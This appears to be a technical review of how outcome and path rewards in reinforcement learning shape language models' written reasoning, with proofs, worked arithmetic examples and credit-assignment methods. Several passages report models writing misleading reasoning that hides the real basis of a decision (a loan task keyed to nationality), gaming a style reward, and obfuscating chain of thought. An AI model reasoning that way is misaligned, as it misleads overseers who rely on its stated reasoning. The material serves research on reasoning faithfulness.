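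The argument depends entirely on the assumption, which has little to do with logic. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" to explain why models write more as training proceeds, and the same argument would work for any feature that accompanies right answers. They also accept that the assumption can fail when a bias from earlier training produces the right answer by a wrong route, in which case the reward reinforces the bias.

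Their evidence compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training on answers alone. Given enough attempts per problem, the untrained model catches up with the trained one in finding right answers. Wen and colleagues instead counted an attempt as successful only if a smaller reasoning model also judged the written reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations for up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

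When the researchers repeated the training, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose slowly from the start. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Outcome rewards therefore seem to make the written reasoning sounder, but they don't necessarily improve how the model uses it.

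### Learning to follow a chain

The policy gradient gives the direction of the next update, not where training ends up. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) works out the end point for a task simple enough to allow proofs.

The task uses two separate chains of numbered vertices, for example 3 → 8 → 1 → 6 and 5 → 2 → 7 → 4. The prompt lists all six connections in any order, followed by a starting vertex, say 8. The model must name the end of the chain that contains 8, which is 6. It writes one vertex at a time, and the attempt ends as soon as it writes 6 or 4. The reward is 1 for 6 and 0 for 4, regardless of what came before. A random guess between the two ends is right half the time.

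The task resembles the path-star puzzle but lacks its main difficulty, because each correct step takes a single lookup, in which the model finds the connection that starts at the current vertex and writes down its other end. The experiment can show whether rewarding only the answer is enough for a model to learn to assemble easy steps into a procedure, but not whether it teaches the model to make a hard first choice.

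Ran-Milo and colleagues first proved that the model needs written steps. For a transformer with any fixed number of layers, there is some chain length at which it cannot name the right end in one pass for every input. Such a transformer, with limited numerical precision, can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. These circuits have constant depth and a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. A TC⁰ circuit that solved the chain task could also decide whether a sequence of shuffles returns five objects to their original order. That problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof therefore assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which complexity theorists widely believe but had not proved when the paper was written.

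The theorem also allows a one-pass model to be almost always right, because the proof requires only one input on which the model fails. If chains of five vertices were long enough to cause a failure, the guaranteed loss of average reward would be about one part in 29 million. The argument does not apply to tasks that a model can solve without written reasoning.

With written steps, even a single-layer transformer can solve the task almost perfectly by moving forward along the chain. But other methods can earn the same reward. A model could step backward most of the time, forward occasionally, and to the other chain almost never. It might take thousands of steps to reach the end of the correct chain, but it would still get the full reward, and every step along that chain, even a backward one, would get a positive path label.

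### Why training finds the direct route

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training on the answer alone still leads to the direct route if enough of the training problems are short. Suppose each chain has length n and a share c of the problems start within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step the model writes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting vertex, including those farther from the end than any in training. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so errors can accumulate over a long chain. With 99 percent reliability per step, the chance of 100 forward steps in a row is about 37 percent.

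The proof treats the model's output as a random walk. Because the vertex numbers carry no information, three kinds of move describe the model's behaviour: one step forward, one step back, or a switch to the other chain. Call a move a long jump if it changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the walk is equally likely to finish on either chain. The chance of success is therefore

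$$S = (1-h)\,S_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S₀ is the chance of success without one. A walk that goes straight to the end has fewer opportunities to jump than one that wanders, which presumably explains why training favours the direct route. Wandering earns the full reward only if the model almost never jumps, and the theorem assumes a starting model that does jump.

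The formula also shows why training needs short problems. When the start is far from the end, an untrained model almost certainly makes a long jump on the way. Its chance of success is then close to one half, and a slightly greater tendency to step forward barely changes that chance. If no training problem starts within a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically the same for a time that grows exponentially with n. This agrees with Frydenlund's results on path-star graphs, where models learned small puzzles once the training data included easier versions. The agreement is more convincing because the two cases involve different training methods.

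The theorems cover only a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax function. Part of the network stays fixed, and training follows the exact average gradient, which removes the sampling noise that makes path labels unreliable in practice. The starting model must also be somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards, so reward training here amplifies a weak ability rather than creating one.

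### Experiments with small and pretrained models

Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped several of these simplifications in their experiments. They trained the whole one-layer model with REINFORCE on sampled attempts, starting from small random weights. With chains of 4, 8 and 12 vertices, the model found the right end in 100, 100 and 99.3 percent of tests, respectively. It did so by going straight along the chain in 100, 99.3 and 94.2 percent of tests. In another run with chains of 12, they trained only on starting points at most four steps from the end. The model then solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that needed eleven steps.

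These results support the claim that short problems are enough. They are weaker evidence that training avoids wandering, because the experiments limited the output to little more than the length of a chain. A model that wandered for long would have run out of space before reaching the end.

The closest test of ordinary language models used shuffled equations, such as x₅ = (x₇ + x₁₄) mod 2. Each problem had 15 variables, all equal to 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one of them. A problem's difficulty was the longest chain of dependencies behind that variable, with 14 links in the hardest problems. The models were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, in versions with 3 billion parameters. The prompt asked for reasoning but suggested no method, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. Accuracy on the hardest problems, in percent, was as follows:

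| Training problems | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 links only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 links | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 links | 91.6 | 98.6 |

The models that trained only on the hardest problems got about half the answers right, which is chance level because every answer is 0 or 1. The models that trained on problems with at most nine links solved more than nine in ten of the 14-link problems. Greater variety in the training data does not explain the difference. In a follow-up, Qwen reached 96.8 percent after training on three difficulty levels, one of them easy, but only 52.9 percent when all three were hard.

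A smaller model with 100 million parameters showed the same pattern less sharply. It had already learned from worked solutions to arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations, and was tested on problems that needed 20. After training on 20-operation problems alone, it solved 43.2 percent of the test problems. Training on a mixture of problems with 10 to 20 operations raised that to 84.8 percent. These scores are generous, because a problem counted as solved if any one of 128 attempts was right.

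Ran-Milo and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a trained model's solutions to find out how the model reached its answers. They used 100 correct solutions from a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant variables form a single chain. GPT-5.1 judged that 98 of them traced the chain back from the requested variable and then computed the values forwards. This describes only what the model wrote, which may differ from how it computed the answers. A model of this size probably can't work through 14 dependent equations without writing anything down, so it probably did use the written values. But nobody tested this by changing a value and checking whether the answer changed too.

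### Rewarding a path through a knowledge graph

In those experiments, steps get credit based on the answer alone. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, also reward the content of the path. They use a medical knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two entities, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A language model writes each multiple-choice question from a path of one or more connected facts. Training questions come from paths of one to three facts, and test questions from paths of two to five.

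Each path is therefore correct as long as the graph is. A path picked by search can be wrong even then, as the wrong enlistment date for Edgar Allan Poe showed. The study can show what path rewards achieve when the path is right, but not how they affect a model when the labels are often wrong.

Kansal and Jha first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 19,660 questions with written reasoning, then applied GRPO to another 5,000. The path reward is

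$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times [\text{at least two matches}],\; 1.5\big)$$

where coverage is the share of the words naming the path's entities that appear in the model's reasoning. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a penalty lowers the reward for repetitive text. A right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. A wrong answer whose reasoning names everything on the path therefore scores 0.5, while a right answer that names none of it scores 0.1. The reward checks neither the order of the facts nor the links between them.

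The fully trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.6 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for a model fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. Its lead was 7.5 points on paths of four facts and 11.1 points on paths of five, both longer than any in training. Kansal and Jha credit the path reward. But they trained no model of this size with an answer reward alone, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

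They did make that comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9 |
| Path only | 79.3 |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 79.5 |
| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | 79.5 |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.0 |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.2 |
| All rewards, including orderly style | 55.2 |

Rewarding steps for matching the path helped as much as rewarding right answers, even though the path reward never checks the answer. Combining the two gave the best result, but the table gives a reason to distrust it. Under GRPO, only differences in reward between attempts matter. A right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one under the first answer reward and 1.1 points more under the second. The two combined rewards should therefore train the model in nearly the same way, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between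 them. Either accuracy varies greatly from one training run to the next, or the runs differed in some other way. In both cases, a lead of 2.7 points over the answer reward is weak evidence that the path adds anything.

Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding orderly style. Half of the reward depended on the reasoning exceeding 20 characters, and the rest on numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". They found it unstable, and the model learned to collect the reward without reasoning better. They give no score for the style reward alone. The mixture of rewards that included it did worse than no reinforcement learning, but this mixture also rewarded similarity to reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the style reward may not be the only cause. Still, rewarding the model for naming the relevant facts evidently works better than rewarding it for looking methodical.

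Even a correct path can include steps that the answer doesn't need. In one printed test question, a 17-year-old with bone cancer may need a drug to rebuild muscle, and the right option concerns the harm that anabolic steroids can do to a fetus. The graph's five-fact path includes brain tumors and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The trained model mentions neither but still chooses the right option, after writing that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age. The model was most accurate on questions with five-fact paths, at 89.3 percent. Kansal and Jha read this as a sign that the model had learned to combine facts, but it could also mean that questions with longer paths did not require more reasoning.

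## The case that path labels leave the role of the reasoning undetermined

A third position holds that path labels often push a model neither toward rationalization nor away from it, whereas both cases so far assume a push in one direction. A label based on the final answer is positive whenever the answer is right, whether the model got it from the written steps or had it before writing them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes such training as rewarding correct outputs "regardless of how they arrive at them". If so, whether a model learns to rationalize depends on things other than the path labels.

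### When the answer ignores the steps

Let z be all the written steps and y* the only correct answer. Write c(z) for the chance that the model gives y* after writing z. The expected reward is the average of c(z) over the steps the model might write, and its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[c(z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[c(z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

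The first term changes which steps the model writes, and the second changes how it answers after writing them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this split in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* for a training method that uses c(z) as the reward instead of checking a sampled answer.

Suppose the model answers equally well whatever reasoning it has written, so c(z) is constant. The reward then acts as a baseline, which has no effect on average, so the first term is zero. Every step, including false and irrelevant ones, has an advantage of zero. The second term still makes the right answer more likely, but nothing in the reward makes the answer depend on the steps again.

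For example, suppose a model must calculate (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). It writes the value of each bracket, correctly 80 percent of the time, and then answers 24 with probability 0.9 whatever it has written. An attempt that starts with 13 − 9 = 5 succeeds as often as one that starts with 13 − 9 = 4, so 90 percent of the attempts containing the error get a positive label. After subtracting a baseline of 0.9, the average label for the error is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, the same as for the correct step.

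### When the answer needs the steps

A second model writes the same brackets equally well but multiplies the two numbers it has written. It answers 24 with probability 0.9 if both are right and never otherwise, so its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576. The same reward now gives its steps very different advantages:

| Step | Answer ignores the steps | Answer uses the steps |
|---|---|---|
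| Right first bracket | 0 | +0.144 |
| Wrong first bracket | 0 | −0.576 |
| Right second bracket, after a right first | 0 | +0.18 |
| Wrong second bracket, after a right first | 0 | −0.72 |
| Any second bracket, after a wrong first | 0 | 0 |

Training improves only the second model's written arithmetic. The chain-following task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed resembles the second model's case, because a transformer can't solve long chains reliably without writing out the steps.

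The reward can also change how much a model relies on its steps, but only if relying on them affects its accuracy. Suppose a model follows its steps in a share λ of attempts and ignores them in the rest, answering directly. Its success rate is 0.576λ + 0.9(1 − λ), so the reward favours ignoring the steps. If answering directly worked only 30 percent of the time, the reward would favour following them. Once the model gets every bracket right, following the steps and answering directly both succeed 90 percent of the time, so the reward favours neither.

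The second term of the gradient can weaken the dependence further, because it also trains the model to answer correctly after bad steps. Zhou, Liu and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Some related methods train the model to write 6 anyway, with full weight, which the researchers suspect encourages poor reasoning. An outcome reward gives such cases a weight of c(z), which is small but not zero if the model nearly always follows its reasoning to 7.

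In the theorem from Wen and colleagues, the advantage of correct reasoning is proportional to α − β, the gap between how often correct and flawed reasoning lead to a right answer. They expect this gap to widen during training, but their own experiment suggests it can also close. On the easier training questions that their model came to answer correctly almost every time, any flawed reasoning must also have led to the right answer almost every time, so there was hardly any gap.

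### Steps that compute and steps that accompany

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalization, and calls steps of the second kind "decorative". To test whether a model relies on its steps, earlier work that they credit to Lanham, Emmons and their colleagues made tasks harder or tampered with the steps. Li and colleagues applied this test to a small Qwen3 model judging whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. Planted errors that changed the verdict also shifted the model's internal activity for several steps, while other planted errors caused only small, brief shifts. They caution that a model that relies on its text may still use reasoning it never writes down.

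In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly distinguishes systems that use chains of thought to reason from systems in which any chains we generate "will play no role". For language models, whether the chain plays a role seems to depend on the task rather than on the system, since GPT-4 needed its steps for multiplication but hardly needed them for addition.

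Rationalization is only one kind of text that can accompany a model's computation without affecting its answer. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* points out that a model may write a calculation down and also carry it out internally. The text is then a true account of how the model got its answer, even though deleting it would not change that answer. The post suggests that this could happen when a step helps early in training and the model later learns to manage without it, but the step stays because nothing in the reward removes it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that people read text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although the training does not justify this reading.

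One experiment fits neither category. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Some models learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the route. Others trained on steps from different mazes. On mazes like those in training, the models with matching steps solved 79.9 percent, those with mismatched steps 83.3 percent, and those with no steps 10.0 percent. So the steps helped even when they had nothing to do with the problem. The extra tokens may have given the models room to compute, or the steps may have made training easier.

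### What the position predicts

For a choice between two possible steps, the argument fits in one line. Let p be the probability of the first step, θ its log-odds, Q₁ and Q₂ the chances of a right answer after each step, and r₁ and r₂ any further reward for the steps themselves. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)\,\big[(Q_1 - Q_2) + (r_1 - r_2)\big]$$

The result should therefore depend on whether the task needs written steps, which sets Q₁ − Q₂, on how the model reasoned before training, which sets p, and on what else the training rewards. In their plainest forms, the three positions then disagree as follows:

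| Situation | Labels teach rationalization | Labels teach stepwise reasoning | Labels leave it undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task doesn't need written steps | Answers stop depending on the steps | Answers come to depend on sound steps | Dependence can go either way |
| Task needs written steps | Dependence stays low and accuracy suffers | Dependence grows | Dependence holds or grows |
| One model starts out using its steps more | Both end with low dependence | Both end with high dependence | The difference largely remains |
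| Extra reward for steps that affect the answer | Works against the label | Adds little | Can decide the result |

The evidence on task need comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, once with reasoning and once answering directly. On some tasks, the trained model's reasoning had little influence on its answer and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it. The reasoning version scored about 5 points lower on average than the direct version on these tasks, and 18 points higher on the others. The third position predicts this pattern, but the tasks differ in many ways and the researchers sorted them only after training.

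Starting habits also seem to matter. Across the same 40 tasks, causal importance before training correlated moderately (0.40) with causal importance afterwards. Valmeekam and colleagues took the models trained on maze records and rewarded them only for correct routes. The model with mismatched records improved from 83.3 to 99.5 percent accuracy, and none of its correct routes followed a valid record. The model with matching records kept them valid in about 98 percent of its correct solutions. But in a separate model trained on matching records of a different type of maze, validity on that type fell from 81 to 43 percent while accuracy rose from 56 to 89 percent. These validity figures don't measure whether the records influenced the answers. Under the formula, valid records may not have helped the model with mismatched records, or it may never have written one for the reward to reinforce.

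*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, shows how a model's habits before training influence its stated reasoning on a task that needs no reasoning steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to assess loan applications, with a reward that depended on a single hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, the model tended to cite the relevant attribute more if citing it had correlated with right answers beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were mostly small.

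Yu and colleagues found that adding causal importance to the reward increased causal importance without reducing accuracy. Some rewards only seem to credit useful reasoning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method, RLPR, that scores the right answer's probability after the reasoning, subtracts a score computed without the reasoning, and clips the difference. The subtracted score depends only on the question, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average training update to the steps, though the clipping can.

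*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes further. It measures how much each step raises the probability of the right answer and divides a length penalty among the steps accordingly, so steps that don't contribute get no credit. This could remove unused steps, but removing them doesn't make a model use the rest. One suggestion in the discussion under *Vestigial reasoning in RL* is that a length penalty on the loan task would probably leave no written reasoning.

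### How far real training departs from the argument

Exact independence is rare and easily lost, as the loan task shows. After training on nationality, the model followed the hidden rule 99.5 percent of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. When forced to answer without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6 or 81.3 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the reasoning was no longer needed and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

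A second test makes that doubtful. Arditi and colleagues took responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and kept the original reasoning. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. The model had apparently learned to write favourable reasoning for Canadians and unfavourable reasoning for Americans, then to follow what it had written. For example, its reasoning treated a small income deficit as a minor concern for one applicant and a serious risk for another who differed only in nationality. The steps helped produce the answer but misstated the reason for it. An outcome reward wouldn't penalize these misleading steps, because they led to the rewarded answer.

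It is less clear how common this is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that misleading reasoning does occur on naturally worded prompts, but rarely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that much of the reasoning text can be removed. Both can be true, because a step can be unnecessary without being misleading.

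The steps can still change when the average gradient is zero, because the same parameters produce both the steps and the answer, and training one can change the other. For example, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained to give safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

If the answer ignores the steps, the reward carries no more information about them than a coin flip would, but sampling noise still makes the steps drift in ways unrelated to whether they are true or useful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied training on coin-flip rewards. A Qwen2.5 mathematics model's writing became steadily less varied under the usual cap on how far one update can move a token's probability, and more varied without it. The paper's theory for the uncapped case explains why, using a choice between two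 options. Random rewards tend to make the model more decisive if its preferred option has a probability below about 82 percent, and less decisive above that.

A higher score after training is not enough to show that the reward distinguished good steps from bad ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

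The largest exception is the search in Chain of Preference Optimization, where path labels originated. The model reads and rates each candidate step. It will probably rate 13 − 9 = 4 above 13 − 9 = 5, and the search will then prefer a path that contains the first. Training favours that step even if the model would have answered 24 after either one. In the formula, r₁ − r₂ is positive although Q₁ − Q₂ is zero. The written arithmetic improves but the answer still doesn't depend on it, which amounts to rationalizing with correct steps. A less careful rater would likewise favour steps that only look right.

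## The variance and bias of a path label

A path label can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance means the same step gets a good label in one attempt and a bad one in the next, depending on what the model writes afterwards. These errors slow learning but average out over many attempts, so only bias, which persists, can keep pushing a model toward rationalization.

Suppose a model has to calculate (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). It starts with the sound step 13 − 9 = 4 in 50 percent of attempts, with a filler step that restates the question in 30 percent, and with the flawed step 13 − 9 = 5 in 20 percent. Attempts that start with the sound step reach the right answer 80 percent of the time. Those that start with the flawed step still do so 30 percent of the time, because the model sometimes corrects the error. After the filler step, the model always writes the sound step next, so these attempts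 also succeed 80 percent of the time. The value at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

| First step | Probability | Chance of success | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Filler | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Flawed | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

In earlier examples, restating the question didn't change the chance of success, so the restatement had an advantage of zero. Here the restatement calculates nothing, but its advantage is positive because a model that restates the question first doesn't make the slip. Filler can have a positive advantage when the policy's average includes mistakes.

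### How many attempts a label needs

An attempt that starts with the sound step earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its reward has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Averaging n such attempts reduces the standard error to 0.4/√n. The advantage of 0.1 is twice the standard error when

$$0.1 = 2 \times \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 64$$

This assumes that the value of 0.70 is already known. Only half of all attempts start with the sound step, so the model needs about 128 attempts at this one question. The flawed step takes far fewer attempts to detect because its advantage is four times as large. Six attempts that contain it are enough, which takes about 30 attempts in total. No number of attempts can separate the sound step from the filler, because attempts with either one succeed equally often.

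Longer solutions make the problem worse. In written reasoning, the state after a step is just the earlier text plus that step. The advantages along an attempt, A₁, A₂ and so on, therefore add up to the final reward minus the value at the start. Each advantage averages zero given the text before it, so the cross terms vanish when we square the sum:

$$R - V(s_0) = \sum_i A_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(s_0)\big(1 - V(s_0)\big) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[A_i^2\big]$$

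The left side of the second equation is at most 0.25. In a solution of 100 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage of a step is therefore at most 0.05. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting an advantage of that size takes about 400 attempts that share the same text up to that step.

A baseline reduces the variance of the update without changing its average. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) measures the quality of an update by its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared size of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of the estimate. For the part of the update that concerns the sound step, this ratio is about 0.014 without a baseline and 0.05 with a baseline of 0.70, so the number of attempts needed for a signal of twice the standard error drops from 276 to 80. Without a baseline, every success strengthens whichever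 step it contains, and failures have no effect. Adding one makes failures count too, including those that follow other steps, which is why 80 attempts can be enough here when the simpler calculation gave 128.

Subtracting 0.70 does not reduce the effect of luck in later steps. Repeated rollouts reduce it by having the model finish the solution many times from the text just after a step and averaging the results. Language models are well suited to this, because restoring a state only means putting the earlier text back into the input. But a single solution takes 3,840 continuations if each of its 20 steps has three candidates and each candidate gets 64 continuations.

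*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes baselines that also use information about what happened later. If the model wrote the first bracket correctly but then wrote 10 − 4 = 5, the failure is weak evidence against the first step, and such a baseline could account for the later error. To keep the update unbiased, the later information must not reveal which step the model took. This is hard to guarantee for text, because later steps tend to repeat or build on earlier ones.

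### What successful paths contain

With enough attempts the scatter disappears, and we can ask what a model learns from the successful paths themselves. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a successful attempt started with step z:

$$P(z \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(z \mid s)\, Q(s, z)}{V(s)}$$

Of the successful attempts, a fraction 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.70 = 0.571 start with the sound step, 0.343 with the filler and 0.086 with the flawed step. A path label therefore marks the flawed step, 13 − 9 = 5, as good in about one in twelve successful attempts.

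Imitating these attempts still helps. A model that chooses its first step in the new proportions, and otherwise continues as before, succeeds 75.7 percent of the time instead of 70. In general, the gain equals the variance of Q across the possible steps divided by V. Here the gain is 0.04/0.70, or about 0.057. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the steps are equally good.

A second round of the same training raises success to 78.3 percent, and further rounds bring it close to 80 percent as the flawed step disappears. The ratio of sound steps to filler stays at the model's original 5 to 3 throughout, because the labels don't favour either one. The model ends up writing the sound step 62.5 percent of the time and the filler 37.5 percent, so it is more accurate than it was at the start but also produces more filler.

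### Hindsight Credit Assignment

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* compares how common a step is on successful paths with how common it was to begin with, instead of imitating the steps on those paths. Its hindsight distribution gives the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given what happened later. The state-conditional version, $h_k(a \mid x, y)$, uses the state y that the agent reached k steps later, and the return-conditional version, $h_z(a \mid x, z)$, uses the total reward, or return, z.

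Theorem 1 rewrites the value of an action using the state-conditional distribution:

$$Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, R_k\right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, $R_k$ is the reward k steps later, in state $X_k$, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The average covers attempts that start with any action, weighted by the policy, so one attempt can provide evidence about actions the agent did not take.

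Theorem 2 uses the return-conditional distribution and averages only over attempts that start with action a. It shows that the average of Z · π/h is V(x), where Z is the return. The average of Z alone is Q(x, a), so subtracting gives the advantage:

$$A(x, a) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{h_z(a \mid x, Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

Theorem 3 applies both results to the policy gradient, where the term Z · π/h acts as a baseline. A baseline that depends on the action normally introduces bias, but this one does not because its average is V(x) for every action.

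In the arithmetic example, only successful attempts have a nonzero return, so the advantage is the credit factor, 1 − π/h, times the chance of success:

| First step | π | h given success | 1 − π/h | Times chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.125 | +0.1 |
| Filler | 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.125 | +0.1 |
| Flawed | 0.2 | 0.086 | −1.333 | −0.4 |

The last column equals the advantages. When the flawed step appears in a successful attempt, this method penalizes it heavily, whereas a path label would reward it. But the filler gets the same credit as the sound step. The credit factor is zero only for a step whose success rate equals the policy's average, so even perfect hindsight wouldn't teach this model to drop its restatements.

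### When the hindsight formula is unbiased

All of this requires the true hindsight distribution for the current policy. Theorem 2 also requires that every return the policy can get from a state remain possible after the action in question. Meulemans and colleagues show how easily the second requirement fails, using a choice between two levers. One always gives a reward of 1, and the policy picks it two thirds of the time. The other always gives a reward of −2. The state's value is 0, so the true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3.

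With rewards of 1 and 0, the condition fails for dead ends. An opening such as 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 puzzle never leads to success, so its return is always 0 and the formula gives it neither credit nor blame. If the flawed step in the arithmetic example never succeeded, its true advantage would be −0.64, but the formula would give 0. The step would still become less likely as the other two became more likely, but at only a fifth of the correct rate.

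The state-conditional version has a different problem with text. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified form of it is identical to REINFORCE. Chains of thought have this property, because the final text contains every step the model wrote. Given that text, the hindsight probability of each written step is 1, so the method credits every step with the full reward, just as the path label does.

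Their remedy is to condition on the reward, or on features that predict it, instead of the full state. An action's contribution is then h/π − 1, which is 0.143 for the sound and filler steps and −0.571 for the flawed step. Multiplying these contributions by the value of 0.70 gives the correct advantages. A dead end has a contribution of −1, so the method also penalizes it correctly.

They tested the idea in a game where an agent can open a door to a treasure at the end only if it picked up a key on its first move. In between, it spends a long time collecting apples of varying worth. With a distance of 100 between key and door, both original versions of the hindsight method barely did better than REINFORCE, even with exact hindsight probabilities. Conditioning on the reward solved the task almost immediately.

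### Estimating the hindsight ratio

If h were known, one attempt could replace 64. The sound step earns a credit of 0.125 after a success and 0 after a failure, so its credit from a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.05, half the advantage. But h/π equals Q/V, so anyone who knows that ratio already knows how good the step is. Estimating h by counting takes about 192 successes, or 274 attempts, before the sound step's share of successes, 0.571, is two standard errors above its original probability of 0.5. The method can save effort only if a helper model learns to predict h in one situation and generalizes to others.

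Small errors in h can change the credit a lot, because the formula divides by h. If the helper put the filler at 0.40 instead of 0.343, the filler's credit would double to 0.2, twice the sound step's. If it put the flawed step at 0.04 instead of 0.086, that step's blame would triple. A helper that had learned nothing and copied the policy would give every step a credit of zero.

The evidence that helper models improve credit assignment is mixed. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested three small tasks designed to make credit assignment difficult, with 100 runs of each. In the Shortcut task, the agent can move to the next state in a chain or jump straight to the end, and it loses a point with every move. The state-conditional method learned to take the shortcut faster than an ordinary policy gradient. It also performed best in a task with noise between an early choice and the final reward that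 choice determined, while the return-conditional method did no better than the policy gradient. In a choice between two actions with overlapping rewards, both methods helped, but only the return-conditional method did when the agent could not see the resulting state.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* repeated the Shortcut experiment 1,000 times with the published code, and the policy gradient did slightly better than the method. The starting returns differed from the original ones, so the set-ups may not have been identical. The thesis attributes the weak results to the helper lagging behind the changing policy. With perfect hindsight, the method clearly beat the policy gradient on all three tasks in the thesis.

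The lag matters more in larger problems. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a direct implementation with neural networks barely learned to play Atari games. To improve it, they started the helper from the policy's own probabilities, so it had to learn only the difference the outcome makes, and replaced raw rewards with advantages. Across 32 games, the improved version did better than a standard method on 10, similarly on 8 and worse on 12, and learned nothing on the other 2.

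Their analysis also shows that if the helper ignores the outcome, positive returns pull the policy toward whatever actions the helper considers likely. Negative returns push it toward the action the helper considers least likely, until the policy takes only that action. The first case is the one to worry about for a language model, because a helper that had learned how successful solutions tend to read, but not which steps made them succeed, would pull the model toward that style.

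Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, found ratios of π to h ranging from 0.006 to 4.019 at a single position in a small grid world. Clipping the ratios to between 0 and 1 made training more stable but slower. In the arithmetic example, clipping would also remove all blame from the flawed step, because lowering its ratio from 2.33 to 1 reduces its credit factor to zero.

Velu and colleagues estimate the ratio indirectly, with three helper models, and their method learned faster than the alternatives in most tests. Its ratios were steadier, but for one action they moved in the opposite direction from the ratios they were meant to approximate. Velu and colleagues also expect problems when returns are always 0 or 1, as they usually are when the reward depends on a correct answer.

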